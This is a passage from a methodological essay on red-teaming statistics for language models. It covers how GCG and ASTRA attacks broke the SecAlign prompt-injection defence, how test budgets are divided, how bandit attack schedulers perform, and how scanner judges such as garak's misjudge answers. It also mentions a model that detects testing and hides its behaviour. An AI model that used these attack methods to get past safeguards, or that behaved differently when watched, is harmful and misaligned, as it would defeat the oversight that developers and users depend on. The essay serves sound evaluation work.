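An optimized search may miss a failure because it targets the wrong string. In the agent tests by Hofer and colleagues, choosing a better target string more than doubled GCG's success rate. Even with the right string, the loss may be a poor guide to which token changes bring the search closer to it.

The search can also get stuck at a local optimum. Extra steps may then achieve nothing, while restarting from a different string might find the failure. If independent campaigns each have a 30% chance of success, one campaign misses the failure 70% of the time, five all miss it 17% of the time, and ten all miss it 3% of the time. Pandya and colleagues recommend random starting strings for this reason, and also suggest searches that change several tokens at once.

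An optimized search may find no failure because its suffixes are too short. If a working attack needs 25 tokens, no number of restarts at 20 tokens will find it. The null result can then be correct for 20-token suffixes but misleading about the model.

### The SecAlign reversal

In the original evaluation of SecAlign, which trains models to ignore instructions in the data they read, GCG succeeded almost 0% of the time with 20 free tokens. Pandya and colleagues later attacked the defended models with both GCG and ASTRA, their attention-based attack. They gave each attack the usual 500 steps, on 40 of the original 208 test examples. The table shows how often the model printed the attacker's chosen word:

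| Free tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

On Mistral, the new loss alone brought the success rate to 75% at the original token limit. On Llama-3, the new loss alone raised the success rate from 12.5% to only 20%, five extra tokens alone raised it to 32.5%, and the two changes together raised it to 57.5%. The extra tokens went before the injected instruction and the original 20 after it, so part of this gain may come from their position.

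Even plain GCG with 20 tokens did better than in the original evaluation. Different starting strings or the choice of examples might explain this. Pandya and colleagues picked 50 examples at random but had to leave out ten, probably the longest, because of hardware limits.

With only 40 examples, the 95% interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%. ASTRA also took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of forward passes. Even with these caveats, the original conclusion that the models resisted nearly every optimized attack does not hold.

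From these results, we can calculate how little GCG's failures had shown. On Llama-3, at least 29 of the 40 examples have a working attack, because ASTRA broke that many with 35 tokens. GCG broke five with 20 tokens. Its q₁ on breakable examples was therefore at most 17%, so a failed run on one example gave at most 0.27 bits of evidence, even if q₀ was zero. At the success rate in the original evaluation, a failed run gave almost no evidence.

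StruQ, an earlier defence that also trains models to ignore instructions in data, could have served as a rough positive control. GCG succeeded against it about 60% of the time, and using that rate as q₁ would have counted each failed run as 1.3 bits. But SecAlign seems to have made the usual loss harder to minimise without removing the weakness. A control needs the same defence to show what a search can do against a defended model. The 29 broken examples now provide such a control, with a weakness that was not planted.

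Other defences have fared like SecAlign. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

### When a strong failed attack is good evidence

Capable attackers don't draw prompts at random, so the test closest to a real attack is to have someone try hard to break the model. Computer security has long used this standard. Nasr and colleagues describe a defence as robust if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, can't reliably get past it. A serious attack that fails may be imperfect evidence of robustness, but it is still usually better than the alternatives.

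The reply holds when the failed attack was at least as strong as the attacks the model will face. The tester must have had at least as much access as a real attacker and must have designed the attack around the defence. The search also needs a high measured q₁ on controls with the same defence, and a low q₀. GCG's failure against SecAlign did not meet this standard, because the attack was generic and its success against StruQ did not carry over to SecAlign.

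The tester's budget also has to be comparable to the attackers' combined budget. Suppose a tester runs one campaign with q₁ = 0.3 and finds nothing. If the model does have the failure and 20 attackers each run the same search independently, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them will find it.

Pandya and colleagues recommend testing a defence at several budgets. Against a strong defence, the success rate should rise only slightly even when the budget grows a lot. SecAlign fails this test, because GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 12.5% to 45% when the token limit increased from 20 to 35. A null result that persists as the tokens, steps and restarts increase is much better evidence than one at a single setting.

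Even then, the target may behave differently from the control. If only the target detects that it is being tested and hides its behaviour, the q₁ measured on the control will be too high for the target, and the formula will overstate how much the failed attack has shown.

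## How should a fixed budget be divided?

A tester can use a fixed budget to test more behaviours, restart a search more times, run more optimization steps in each run or sample more answers from each input. The best division depends on whether the tester wants to find many failures or support a strong claim about coverage.

For example, a tester might have a budget of 10,000 queries and behaviours whose success rates follow the Beta law described earlier, with an average of 9.1%. One attempt at each of 10,000 behaviours would elicit about 910, while 100 attempts at each of 100 behaviours would elicit about 74. Trying each behaviour once therefore produces about 12 times as many failures, but a single refusal is weak evidence about that behaviour. With 100 attempts at each, the tester can say with 95% confidence that none of the 26 or so behaviours not elicited has a success rate above about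 8%, after correcting for testing 100 behaviours.

### More behaviours or more attempts at each?

To elicit as many different behaviours as possible, the tester should work in rounds, making one attempt per round at each behaviour not yet elicited. Under the same Beta law, the chance that the next attempt at a behaviour succeeds falls from 9.1% at first to 2.8% after 10 failures and 0.4% after 100. An attempt is therefore more likely to succeed on an untried behaviour than on one where earlier attempts have failed.

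*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) tested this rule on 164 coding problems. With 164 attempts in total, Llama-3.1-8B solved 63.9% of the problems when it made one attempt at each, and 10.7% when it made eight attempts at a problem before moving on. With five times as many attempts, the figures were 88.2% and 52.2%. The gap is probably exaggerated because, judging by the numbers, the model used all eight attempts even when an early one had worked. Coding problems also come with reliable tests, whereas a judge in red-teaming can raise a false alarm, and a tester who drops a behaviour after one may never find the real failure.

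### Optimizing or sampling?

Beyer and colleagues studied how to divide compute between improving a prompt and sampling more answers to it. They ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, stored the prompt from every step and sampled many answers to each prompt. They could then calculate how well different divisions of the compute would have worked.

One optimization step took as much compute as 35 sampled answers for PAIR, 92 for GCG and 322 for AutoDAN. The highest figure was 392, for a GCG variant that uses a judge to score answers during the search. Yet most of these attacks normally sample only one answer, at the end of the search.

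Sampling 100 to 200 answers and running far fewer optimization steps matched the harm score of that standard setup with the least compute, reducing it by up to a factor of 100. At equal compute, sampling more answers raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. For higher harm scores, the best number of answers was close to 500, the most that the researchers tried, so the true optimum may be higher. Sampling all the answers at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the run.

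Sampling more answers also changed which model looked safer. With one answer per request, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 32% to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers per request, it succeeded on 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama.

Sampling did so well partly because most attacks barely improved their prompts. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced later prompts that worked better than the first. GCG mostly reduced refusals and had little effect on how harmful the other answers were.

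Some optimization is still worthwhile. The researchers also tried GCG with a loss that encourages the model to begin its answers in many different ways. On Llama 3.1 8B, running five steps with this loss and then sampling 50 answers gave a success rate of 64%, compared with 65% for sampling 1,000 answers to the unaltered request. The five steps and 50 answers together used about as much compute as sampling 510 answers. Running 250 steps before sampling the 50 answers raised the success rate to 84%, but used as much compute as sampling about 23,000 answers.

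The judge often flagged harmless answers. Two people checked 400 answers that it had flagged, and only 59% of those from the single-answer setup were harmful. Where the judge had flagged just one of many answers, 54% were harmful. After a correction for these errors, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was still higher with 50 answers (62%) than with one (25%). However, the correction assumes that the judge's errors on the same request are independent, and a judge that misinterprets a request may make the same mistake every time. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

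### One long run or several short ones?

If a 500-query campaign has a 30% chance of success, there is a 51% chance that at least one of two independent campaigns succeeds. A single 1,000-query campaign is therefore better only if it succeeds more than 51% of the time, and searches that get stuck at local optima often don't.

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared standard GCG with a broader search that used the same total of 500 steps. They used GCG to optimize one suffix for 20 behaviours on Llama-2-7B and measured its success on HarmBench's 200 test behaviours. Standard GCG made one run of 500 steps. The broader search made ten runs of 30 steps, continued four of the resulting suffixes for 50 steps each, and picked the best of the 14 suffixes.

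The success rate on Llama-2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, and the average on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. Some of the gain came from choosing suffixes by a new method that gives extra weight to the behaviours with the highest loss. The success rate on Llama-2 was 55.0% when the researchers used this method only to pick the four suffixes to continue, and 65.2% when they used it only for the final choice. They did not report a test that kept the short runs but chose suffixes by ordinary loss throughout.

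A separate test supports breadth more directly. With the total fixed at 500 steps, starting with several runs generally worked better than starting with one, and results often peaked at around ten runs. With more than that, too few steps probably remained to continue the best suffixes.

The search also took 195 minutes instead of 471. Xiao and colleagues credit the staged search, but both methods took the same number of steps, so the reason for the speedup isn't clear. The gain was smaller with Yi-1.5-9B as the source model (70.5% to 81.0%), and a note in the paper says the standard deviations for that test are placeholders.

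A tester who doesn't know how long a run should be can use a restart schedule that Luby and colleagues devised in 1993. Its run lengths are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, multiplied by a chosen unit. With a unit of 30 steps, the first seven runs take 360 steps. The expected number of steps to reach a success is provably within a logarithmic factor of the number needed with the best fixed run length.

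*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) tested this schedule in a search for control policies, not in red-teaming. One session of 160 iterations came close to the best mix of run lengths chosen in hindsight from 730 iterations. With a unit of one iteration, however, the schedule needed up to 2.8 times the optimal budget, because most iterations went to runs too short to make progress.

### When do cheap random tests beat systematic ones?

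Software engineers have compared random testing with partition testing, which divides the inputs into groups and tests each group. Simulations in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) suggested that random testing may often be more cost-effective. Hamlet and Taylor later repeated the experiments with other settings and found that partition testing performed better, but only slightly.

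Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, worked out how much more a systematic test can cost before random testing becomes the better choice. They assume that either every input in a group reveals the same error or none does. A systematic tester tries each group once, at c times the cost of a random test, while a random tester may hit the same group repeatedly. Both want to reach groups that together contain a share x of all inputs. For x above about 63%, random testing should get there first if

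c > 1/(e × x × (1 − x)), where e ≈ 2.718

At x = 90%, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds. This is the highest limit for any arrangement of groups. If all groups are the same size, the limit is −ln(1 − x)/x, or about 2.6, so the systematic test must take less than about 26 milliseconds.

The limit is different when the aim is to find the most errors with a budget of n random tests. If there are k groups and the smallest group with an error contains a share q of all inputs, systematic testing can find at least as many errors only if

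c ≤ (n/k)/(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

Suppose the inputs fall into 1,000 groups, the budget covers 1,000 random tests, and the only failing group contains one input in a million. A systematic test, which tries a new group each time, can then use up to about 1,000 times as much of the budget as a random test before random testing becomes the better choice. Systematic testing can therefore justify using much more of the budget per test when failures are rare but sit in groups that the tester can list.

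On a hosted model, a query from a list usually costs the same as a random one. When c = 1 and the groups are equal in size, the list is at least as good as random sampling because it never repeats a group. The list becomes more expensive when a language model has to write a prompt for each cell and check that it fits. The formula also assumes that prompts in the same cell give the same result. This rarely holds for language models, where one prompt may fail while the next doesn't, so a finished grid is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

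Böhme and Paul also propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when the expected time to reach a new group at random exceeds c, the time one systematic test takes. With equal groups and c = 2, the switch comes once random testing has reached half the groups. In simulations, this combination roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods.

### Bandit allocation

A bandit algorithm shifts the budget towards options that have worked, while still trying the others occasionally. Thompson sampling, a common version, keeps a Beta distribution for each attack's success rate. Before each request, it draws a random value from every distribution and tries the attacks in order, highest value first. A success adds 1 to that attack's α and a failure adds 1 to its β. An attack with few results has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes high enough for it to be tried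 again.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compared Thompson sampling with a fixed order based on past success rates. Each method had up to five attempts at each of 100 requests, drawing on a library of 30 attacks and stopping at the first success. On GPT-5.2, the two methods elicited almost the same share of behaviours (77.6% for Thompson sampling and 77.0% for the fixed order). When the researchers added LlamaGuard, a filter that changed which attacks worked, Thompson sampling reached 25.4% and the fixed order 19.0%. With no past results to start from, Thompson sampling reached 64% on unfiltered GPT-5.2, compared with 19% for a random order.

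On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the old ranking was still accurate, the bandit did worse than the fixed order, succeeding on the first attempt for 86.2% of requests compared with 92.0%. Changing the order of the requests moved the bandit's five-attempt success rate by 2 to 8 points, so a difference of a few points between two models may come from request order alone.

Bandits can find many more failures without covering many more kinds. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, combined harmful requests with jailbreak tactics from a pool of about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics. At each of 10,000 trials, a small neural network scored 500 random combinations, and an attacker model turned the chosen one into a prompt. The results on Llama-3-70B were:

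| How the search chose combinations | Successes | Different requests among the successes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 |
| Bandit set to explore | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Bandit set to exploit | 4,500 | 1,052 |

The exploiting bandit had five times as many successes as random choice but covered 22% more requests. The exploring bandit had about a third as many successes as the exploiting one but covered more requests than either the exploiting bandit or random choice.

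### What bandits and early stopping do to estimates

The random search by Zymet and colleagues estimates that combinations from the pool succeed 8.8% of the time with that attacker and judge. The exploiting bandit's 45% doesn't estimate this rate, because the bandit selected combinations whose predicted success rates were high. A tester could correct for this selection by weighting each result, but would need to know how likely the bandit was to pick each combination.

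Measured success rates for individual attacks are also biased. For example, suppose an attack succeeds half the time, and testers drop it if the first attempt fails but otherwise try it once more. The measured rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5%. The average is too low because attacks that fail at first don't get further attempts that could raise their measured rate.

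Stopping at the first success causes a different bias, which can make the estimated success rate too high. If an attack succeeds on 10% of attempts, dividing one success by the number of attempts gives an average estimate of about 26%. Pooling attempts across behaviours can make the estimate too low. If half the behaviours succeed on 50% of attempts and the other half on 1%, the average rate is 25.5%. Stopping each at its first success gives about two successes per 102 attempts, or 2%, because nearly all the attempts go to the hard behaviours.

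Early stopping doesn't bias ASR@N for N up to the maximum number of attempts, since ASR@N depends only on whether a success occurred within N attempts. Stopping a random test at its first failure is also harmless when the planned claim is "no failures in 3,000 draws". But restarting the test after a failure can make a target look safer than it is. A target that fails on 0.1% of draws passes such a test about 5% of the time, so a tester who runs it up to 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a clean run to report.

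### A plan for 10,000 queries

A tester who wants both failures and a coverage claim could divide 10,000 queries as follows:

| Use | Queries | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random draws | 3,000 | A failure rate below about 0.1% on the stated distribution |
| A finished enumeration | 2,000 | No failure observed anywhere in the stated set |
| Ten fresh campaigns | 5,000 | Lower odds of one chosen failure, depending on how often the search finds it in positive controls |

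This division is based on judgement rather than calculation. The 0.1% figure is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate if none of the 3,000 random draws fails. If one fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. Spending all 10,000 queries on random draws would lower the zero-failure bound only to 0.03%, and would still almost certainly miss a failure that occurs on one prompt in a million.

The tester should choose a set small enough to test completely with 2,000 queries. If the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the set could be 40 requests in each of 50 templates. If its answers vary, each cell needs the 59 draws calculated earlier for a 5% failure rate, so 2,000 queries cover only 33 cells.

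A tester could run ten campaigns on one behaviour, each starting from scratch with 500 queries. If the search finds the failure in 30% of runs on a suitable positive control and never succeeds on a model without it, ten independent misses cut the odds that the target has it by a factor of about 35. Running one campaign on each of ten behaviours instead would probably find more failures, but a miss would reduce the odds for that behaviour by only 30%.

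The tester must fix the random draws before the adaptive search starts. This means saving the distribution, random seed, number of draws, judge and model version, and preferably the list of prompts. Otherwise, findings from the search can influence what the random test measures. For example, a tester who learns from the search that the target fails on Welsh requests might restrict the distribution to English ones. The resulting bound would be correct for English requests, but the tester would have chosen them because the target was likely to pass.

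The search may use the results of the random draws, for example by starting from a prompt that nearly worked, because those draws are already complete. But the search's own queries can't count towards the 3,000 random draws. If the developer changes the model in response to a failure, the tester needs 3,000 new draws for a new bound, because rerunning the old prompts would only show whether the fix worked on those prompts.

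### With 500 queries

Dividing 500 queries in the same proportions would leave 150 random draws, for a bound of 2%, and 250 queries for campaigns, which is half of one campaign in the larger plan. A tester who wants to make a coverage claim would do better to drop the campaigns and use 300 queries for random draws, for a bound of 1%, and 200 for the pairwise design described earlier, which covers 20 topics, 10 phrasings and 5 languages.

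If the aim is to find failures, the tester can try up to five known attacks on each of 100 behaviours, starting with the attacks that have worked best on similar models. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, this approach elicited 77 of 100 behaviours on GPT-5.2 with an average of 2.6 attempts each. A budget of 500 queries would cover all the attempts if each took one query, but some attacks may need several.

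### With access to the weights

A tester with the weights should budget in FLOPs, because random draws then use a much smaller share of the budget relative to campaigns. By Beyer and colleagues' accounting, processing a prompt and generating a 256-token answer takes about 7 × 10¹² FLOPs on Llama 3.1 8B. The 3,000 random draws would use about 13% as much compute as one standard GCG run of 500 steps. The tester could make 30,000 draws and lower the bound to 0.01% with about as much compute as 1.3 runs, not counting the compute used by the judge.

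The compute needed for enumeration also falls. Measuring the loss of all 100,000 one-token endings on one request takes about 40% as many loss evaluations as a GCG run. The tester can then generate answers for only the endings with the lowest losses. Because the answers for the other endings go unchecked, this method can't show that no one-token ending causes a failure.

For the campaigns, the tester could make ten GCG runs of 30 steps, continue the best four for 50 more steps, and sample 200 answers with each of the 14 resulting suffixes. Sampling these 2,800 answers would add only about 6% to the compute used for the 500 GCG steps. Someone should read the answers that the judge flags, because even a 1% error rate on harmless answers would produce up to 28 false alarms.

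## What should a scanner report?

A scanner is a ready-made red-teaming program that combines attacks with judges and prints a report. It could print "no vulnerabilities found" after a complete enumeration, a random sample with no failures, or ten unsuccessful search campaigns, although each supports a different claim. It could also print this message after a scan in which the judge missed every failure.

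### What current scanners do

garak, a free scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, has more than 190 probes, each of which is a family of attacks. Some probes send fixed prompts, while others adapt to the target, so a single garak report can mix lists with optimized searches. A detector, garak's name for a judge, then labels each answer as a hit or a pass.

By default, garak selects all probes and sends each prompt five times. Probes with adjustable size target at most 256 prompts, or 1,280 queries. If all 1,280 answers pass and are treated as independent draws, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.23%. If the five answers to each prompt always agree, there are effectively only 256 trials, and the bound is 1.2%. A prompt that fails 5% of the time still passes all five tries 77% of the time.

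The *Reporting* page of garak's documentation describes hit@k, which is ASR@N calculated for prompts instead of behaviours. In the page's example, each of five prompts produces one hit in five answers, so hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%. A default run reports both. To get success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, a tester can add k = 10 to the settings and raise the number of answers per prompt to 100, which takes 20 times as many queries as the default.

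When garak has at least 30 results, it also prints a 95% bootstrap interval. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies between them. If there are no hits, every new sample also has none, so a plain bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The page gives no separate rule for this case. An exact upper bound would be more useful, and for 30 independent results with no hits it is 9.5%.

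In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) assessed two other scanners, PyRIT and promptfoo, for use without a human operator. PyRIT is free, but its developers still label it an alpha version and change its scoring interface between minor releases, which makes old results harder to reproduce. The free tier of promptfoo is limited to 10,000 probes a month. Such scanners automate adaptive attacks such as PAIR, so their reports should count campaigns as well as messages.

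AI developers' reports often omit basic numbers. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures described how strongly the trials depended on one another. Without the number of trials, a reader can't calculate even the simplest bound.

### Answers that nobody can score

Some queries end in an error, a block by the provider or an answer that the judge can't read. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT recorded such cases as failed attacks, which makes the target look safer than it is. They expect the effect to be largest where attacks are working, because a partly harmful answer is more likely to trigger a block. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of it.

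garak counts these outputs separately and leaves them out of the success rate. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, does the same with attacks that end in an error. The sample result in Strands Agents' *Reading the report* gives three successes in five attacks and states that it excluded a sixth. The toolkit also excludes an attack if the attacker model refused to play its part, unless the target had already failed.

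Excluding these cases is better than counting them as passes, but it can still hide failures. Suppose 3,000 random draws produce no failures, but 60 of the answers can't be scored. The other 2,940 give an upper bound of 0.10%, but if all 60 were failures, the failure rate in the sample was 2%. The bound therefore applies only to requests with scoreable answers, and the report should give the number of exclusions. If a filter in the finished product blocked the 60 answers, users would never have seen them, so the tester can reasonably count them as passes for the product but not for the model.

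### How judge errors change the result

If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 on average, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless answers. A person can remove false alarms by reading the flagged answers, but a poor judge may flag too many to read.

Noumi and colleagues calculate an example in which 5% of attacks succeed and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 attacks, it flags 330 answers, of which only 45 are harmful. They then add a second judge that checks only the flagged answers and flags 85% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. This leaves about 67 answers, of which 38 are harmful. The error rates are assumed, and the improvement shrinks if both judges make the same mistakes, as two prompts to the same model often will.

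The second judge makes a clean result weaker, though, because the two judges together catch only 76.5% of failures. Suppose judges catch a share η of failures and the true failure rate is p. They then flag real failures on a share pη of draws. If they flag nothing in n draws, the rule of three puts pη below about 3/n, so

p < 3/(nη)

With 3,000 clean draws, the bound is 0.11% for the first judge alone and 0.13% for both. A scanner can avoid this trade-off by using the second judge to sort findings and basing its clean results on the first alone.

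The tester also has to estimate η, the share of failures the judge catches. If a judge catches 41 of 50 known failures, the best estimate of η is 82%, but the true value could be as low as 71% at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean draws, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.12% if η is 82% and 0.14% if η is 71%.

Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page calls η "hit recall" and explains how garak's developers measure it on labelled answers. They have not evaluated every detector, and when a detector has no error rates, garak calculates the interval as if the detector were perfect. The interval for an untested detector can therefore look more precise than that for a tested one.

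### How much do garak's judges disagree?

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models and collected about 23,000 answers. They used version 0.13.2, which is older than the one described above. They labelled each answer twice, once with garak's default detectors, most of which look for keywords or text patterns, and once with a language model, Grok-4.1.

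The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

The researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to find out which labels were better. Across the 22 categories, the labels from garak's detectors matched the reference on 72% of answers and Grok's matched it on 89%, though garak's detectors came closer to the reference in four categories. The reference labels matched those of a human reader, the study's first author, on 93% of 200 answers.

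In the category with 97% disagreement, garak's detector agreed with the reference on 2% of answers. Random yes-or-no guesses would agree much more often, so the detector and the reference probably used different definitions of success.

Erez and colleagues conclude that reported success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst-case margin, not a change they observed. They calculate it as the share of answers on which Grok and the reference disagreed. The success rate would be off by the full margin only if every disagreement went the same way, and in practice some will cancel out. (The margin should be about 40 points in one category, where the two agreed on only 59.5% of answers.)

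Better judging added little to the cost of a scan. Running all the attacks cost about $15. Using Grok instead of garak's detectors in the few categories where this helped most cost another $0.15 and raised overall agreement with the reference from 72% to 82%. Replacing the detectors in more categories raised agreement to 88.6% for $1.66. Replacing all of them cost $5.25 and gave 89.3%, slightly less than the best mixture. The researchers used the same labels to choose the replacements and to score them, so the gains on new answers may be a little smaller.

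### When can two success rates be compared?

A buyer may want to compare one model's 20% attack success rate with another's 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a comparison is valid only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

Their main example of breaking the first condition is the study by Huang and colleagues, which jailbroke models by changing their decoding settings. On Llama 2 13B, the study reported a success rate of 89% for this method and 31% for GCG. However, for its own method it sampled eight answers per request at each of 49 settings and counted the request as a success if the best of the 392 answers was harmful, while GCG had one answer per request. A method that succeeds on 1% of answers would elicit 98% of behaviours in 392 independent tries.

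Chouldechova and colleagues then separated the effect of the settings from the effect of the repeats by drawing 49 answers per request at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

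This suggests a simple baseline of sending the original request, unchanged, as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Unchanged requests succeeded at least once for 83% of 160 behaviours on Llama-2-7B, with 50 answers per request at temperature 2.0. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts each, the best reached 88% on the same model, and most stayed below 60%.

The two studies used different judges, and text generated at temperature 2.0 is often incoherent, so the 83% may include false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at temperature 0.8, with 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged requests. The measured success rate was 100% with a check for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It was about 42% in an informal reading. The baseline is still worth running, but the same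 judge should score both the baseline and the attack.

How a search divides its attempts can also change which attack ranks higher. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed up to 25 answers, from five separate searches, for an attack that rewrites the request, but only one for a nested-fiction template. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of behaviours and the template on 32%. When they allowed both attacks up to five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and the template rose to 66%.

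Even with equal attempts, a judge can make equally safe models look different. The expected success rate is

measured rate = η × true rate + φ × (1 − true rate)

where φ is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers on the first model, the measured rate is 46%. If the figures are 90% and 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%.

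Andriushchenko and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Their judges often misclassified a distinctive safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. A scanner can correct for judge errors by solving the equation for the true rate, but this requires η and φ for the model under test. Averages from other models may not apply.

Test prompts can also fail to test what they are meant to. The study of 17 jailbreaks used prompts that were supposed to break providers' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts about political activity against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it for only one, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. A high success rate on such prompts doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

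In *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, promptfoo co-founder D'Angelo points out that research groups choose their own prompts and their own definitions of an attempt and a success. A scanner that prints a success rate should therefore also print the number of attempts, the judge's version and the baseline result for unchanged requests.

### Hidden budgets

A query count can leave out much of the work behind an attack. The bandit search by Zymet and colleagues found a jailbreak for nearly every HarmBench behaviour within 150 attempts per behaviour. But Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the bandit had trained for 10,000 trials before the test began. A run of that length took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time.

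The 10,000 training trials add 50 attempts per behaviour if a tester spreads them over 200 behaviours, but 10,000 if the tester checks only one. The bandit also worked on a different model without retraining, so a log of queries to the final target might contain none of the training trials.

Whether to count this preparation depends on what the report is for. An attacker who can download a trained bandit needs only the 150 attempts, so 150 is the right figure for judging the danger to a product. A comparison of search methods should also count the training. A report can serve both purposes by listing queries to the target separately from preparation, which includes training, screening on stand-in models and tuning.

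The total number of attacks in a scan run by an AI agent can obscure how few were made on each goal. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with an 85% success rate. The attacks covered 68 goals, or about ten attacks per goal. Even if ten independent attacks on a goal all failed, the upper bound on its success rate would be 26%.

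Kimi 2.5 was both the attacker and the judge. A search guided by a judge may learn to produce answers that fool that judge, so a different judge should make the final decision. The agent's developers chose Kimi partly because other models sometimes refused to write attacks. If a scanner doesn't record these refusals, an untested goal can look like one on which the target was safe.

### A report template

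Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a clean result and argues that developers already have most of the information. The shorter version below keeps the fields a reader needs to understand the claim. It is filled in for three invented tests based on the 10,000-query plan, none of which found a failure.

| Field | Enumeration | Random sample | Optimized search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set or distribution | 40 listed requests in each of 50 listed templates | Customer requests from October 2026, one per user | One named behaviour |
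| Search method | Every prompt, at temperature 0 | Independent draws with a saved seed, at the product's settings | Named attack program and attacker model |
| Trial unit | Prompt | Request | Campaign |
| Budget spent | 2,100 queries | 3,000 queries | 5,000 queries to the target and 30,000 to controls |
| Repeats | One answer per prompt, with 100 prompts sent a second time as a check | One answer per request | Ten fresh campaigns of 500 queries |
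| Judge error | Caught 41 of 50 known failures | Caught 41 of 50 known failures | Included in the control results |
| Positive control | Not needed, because the search tries the whole set | Not needed for a rate on this distribution | Succeeded in 9 of 30 campaigns on a model with the failure and 0 of 30 on one without it |
| Bound | At most one failing prompt missed, at 95% confidence | Failure rate below 0.12%, at 95% confidence | Odds of the failure cut by a factor of about 35, but possibly only 2 |
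| Claim licensed | About these 2,000 prompts | About requests like these | About this behaviour and this search |

Judge error matters even when the enumeration is complete. A judge that misses 18% of failures has an 18% chance of missing a single failing prompt and a 3% chance of missing both if there are two. If it flags no failures, the set therefore contains at most one failing prompt at 95% confidence, assuming the judge's misses are independent. If the judge always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the set could contain many more.

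For the random sample, dividing the ordinary bound of 0.10% by 0.82 gives 0.12%. This bound holds only for the named distribution. NIST's AI 800-3 report on benchmark statistics makes a similar distinction, giving wider intervals for accuracy in general than for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions.

The factor of 35 for the optimized search assumes that the success rates measured on the controls are exact. With only 30 campaigns on each control, the true rate could be as low as 17% on the model with the failure and as high as 9.5% on the model without it. If both rates were at these limits, ten failed campaigns would cut the odds that the tested model has the failure by a factor of only 2.3. The 60 control campaigns also took 30,000 queries, compared with 5,000 for the test itself. A company can reuse the control results for many tests of similar models, but the first test requires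 35,000 queries in total.

After the enumeration, the scanner could print:

> We tried all 2,000 prompts in this set on this model version, and our judge flagged no failures. Allowing for answers the judge may have missed, we are 95% confident that at most one of these prompts causes a failure. We did not test other prompts.

After the random sample, it could print:

> Our judge flagged no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen customer requests from October 2026. We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 800 such requests cause a failure. This estimate does not cover deliberate attacks.

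After the optimized search, it could print:

> None of ten separate 500-query campaigns produced this behaviour. The same search succeeded in 9 of 30 campaigns on a model known to have the problem and in none of 30 on a model without it. The result makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

If some answers could not be scored, each statement would need another sentence, such as "We could not score 60 answers and left them out." For a default garak probe at the 256-prompt limit, the first sentence could be "None of the 256 prompts produced a hit in five answers each."

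### Should there be one score?

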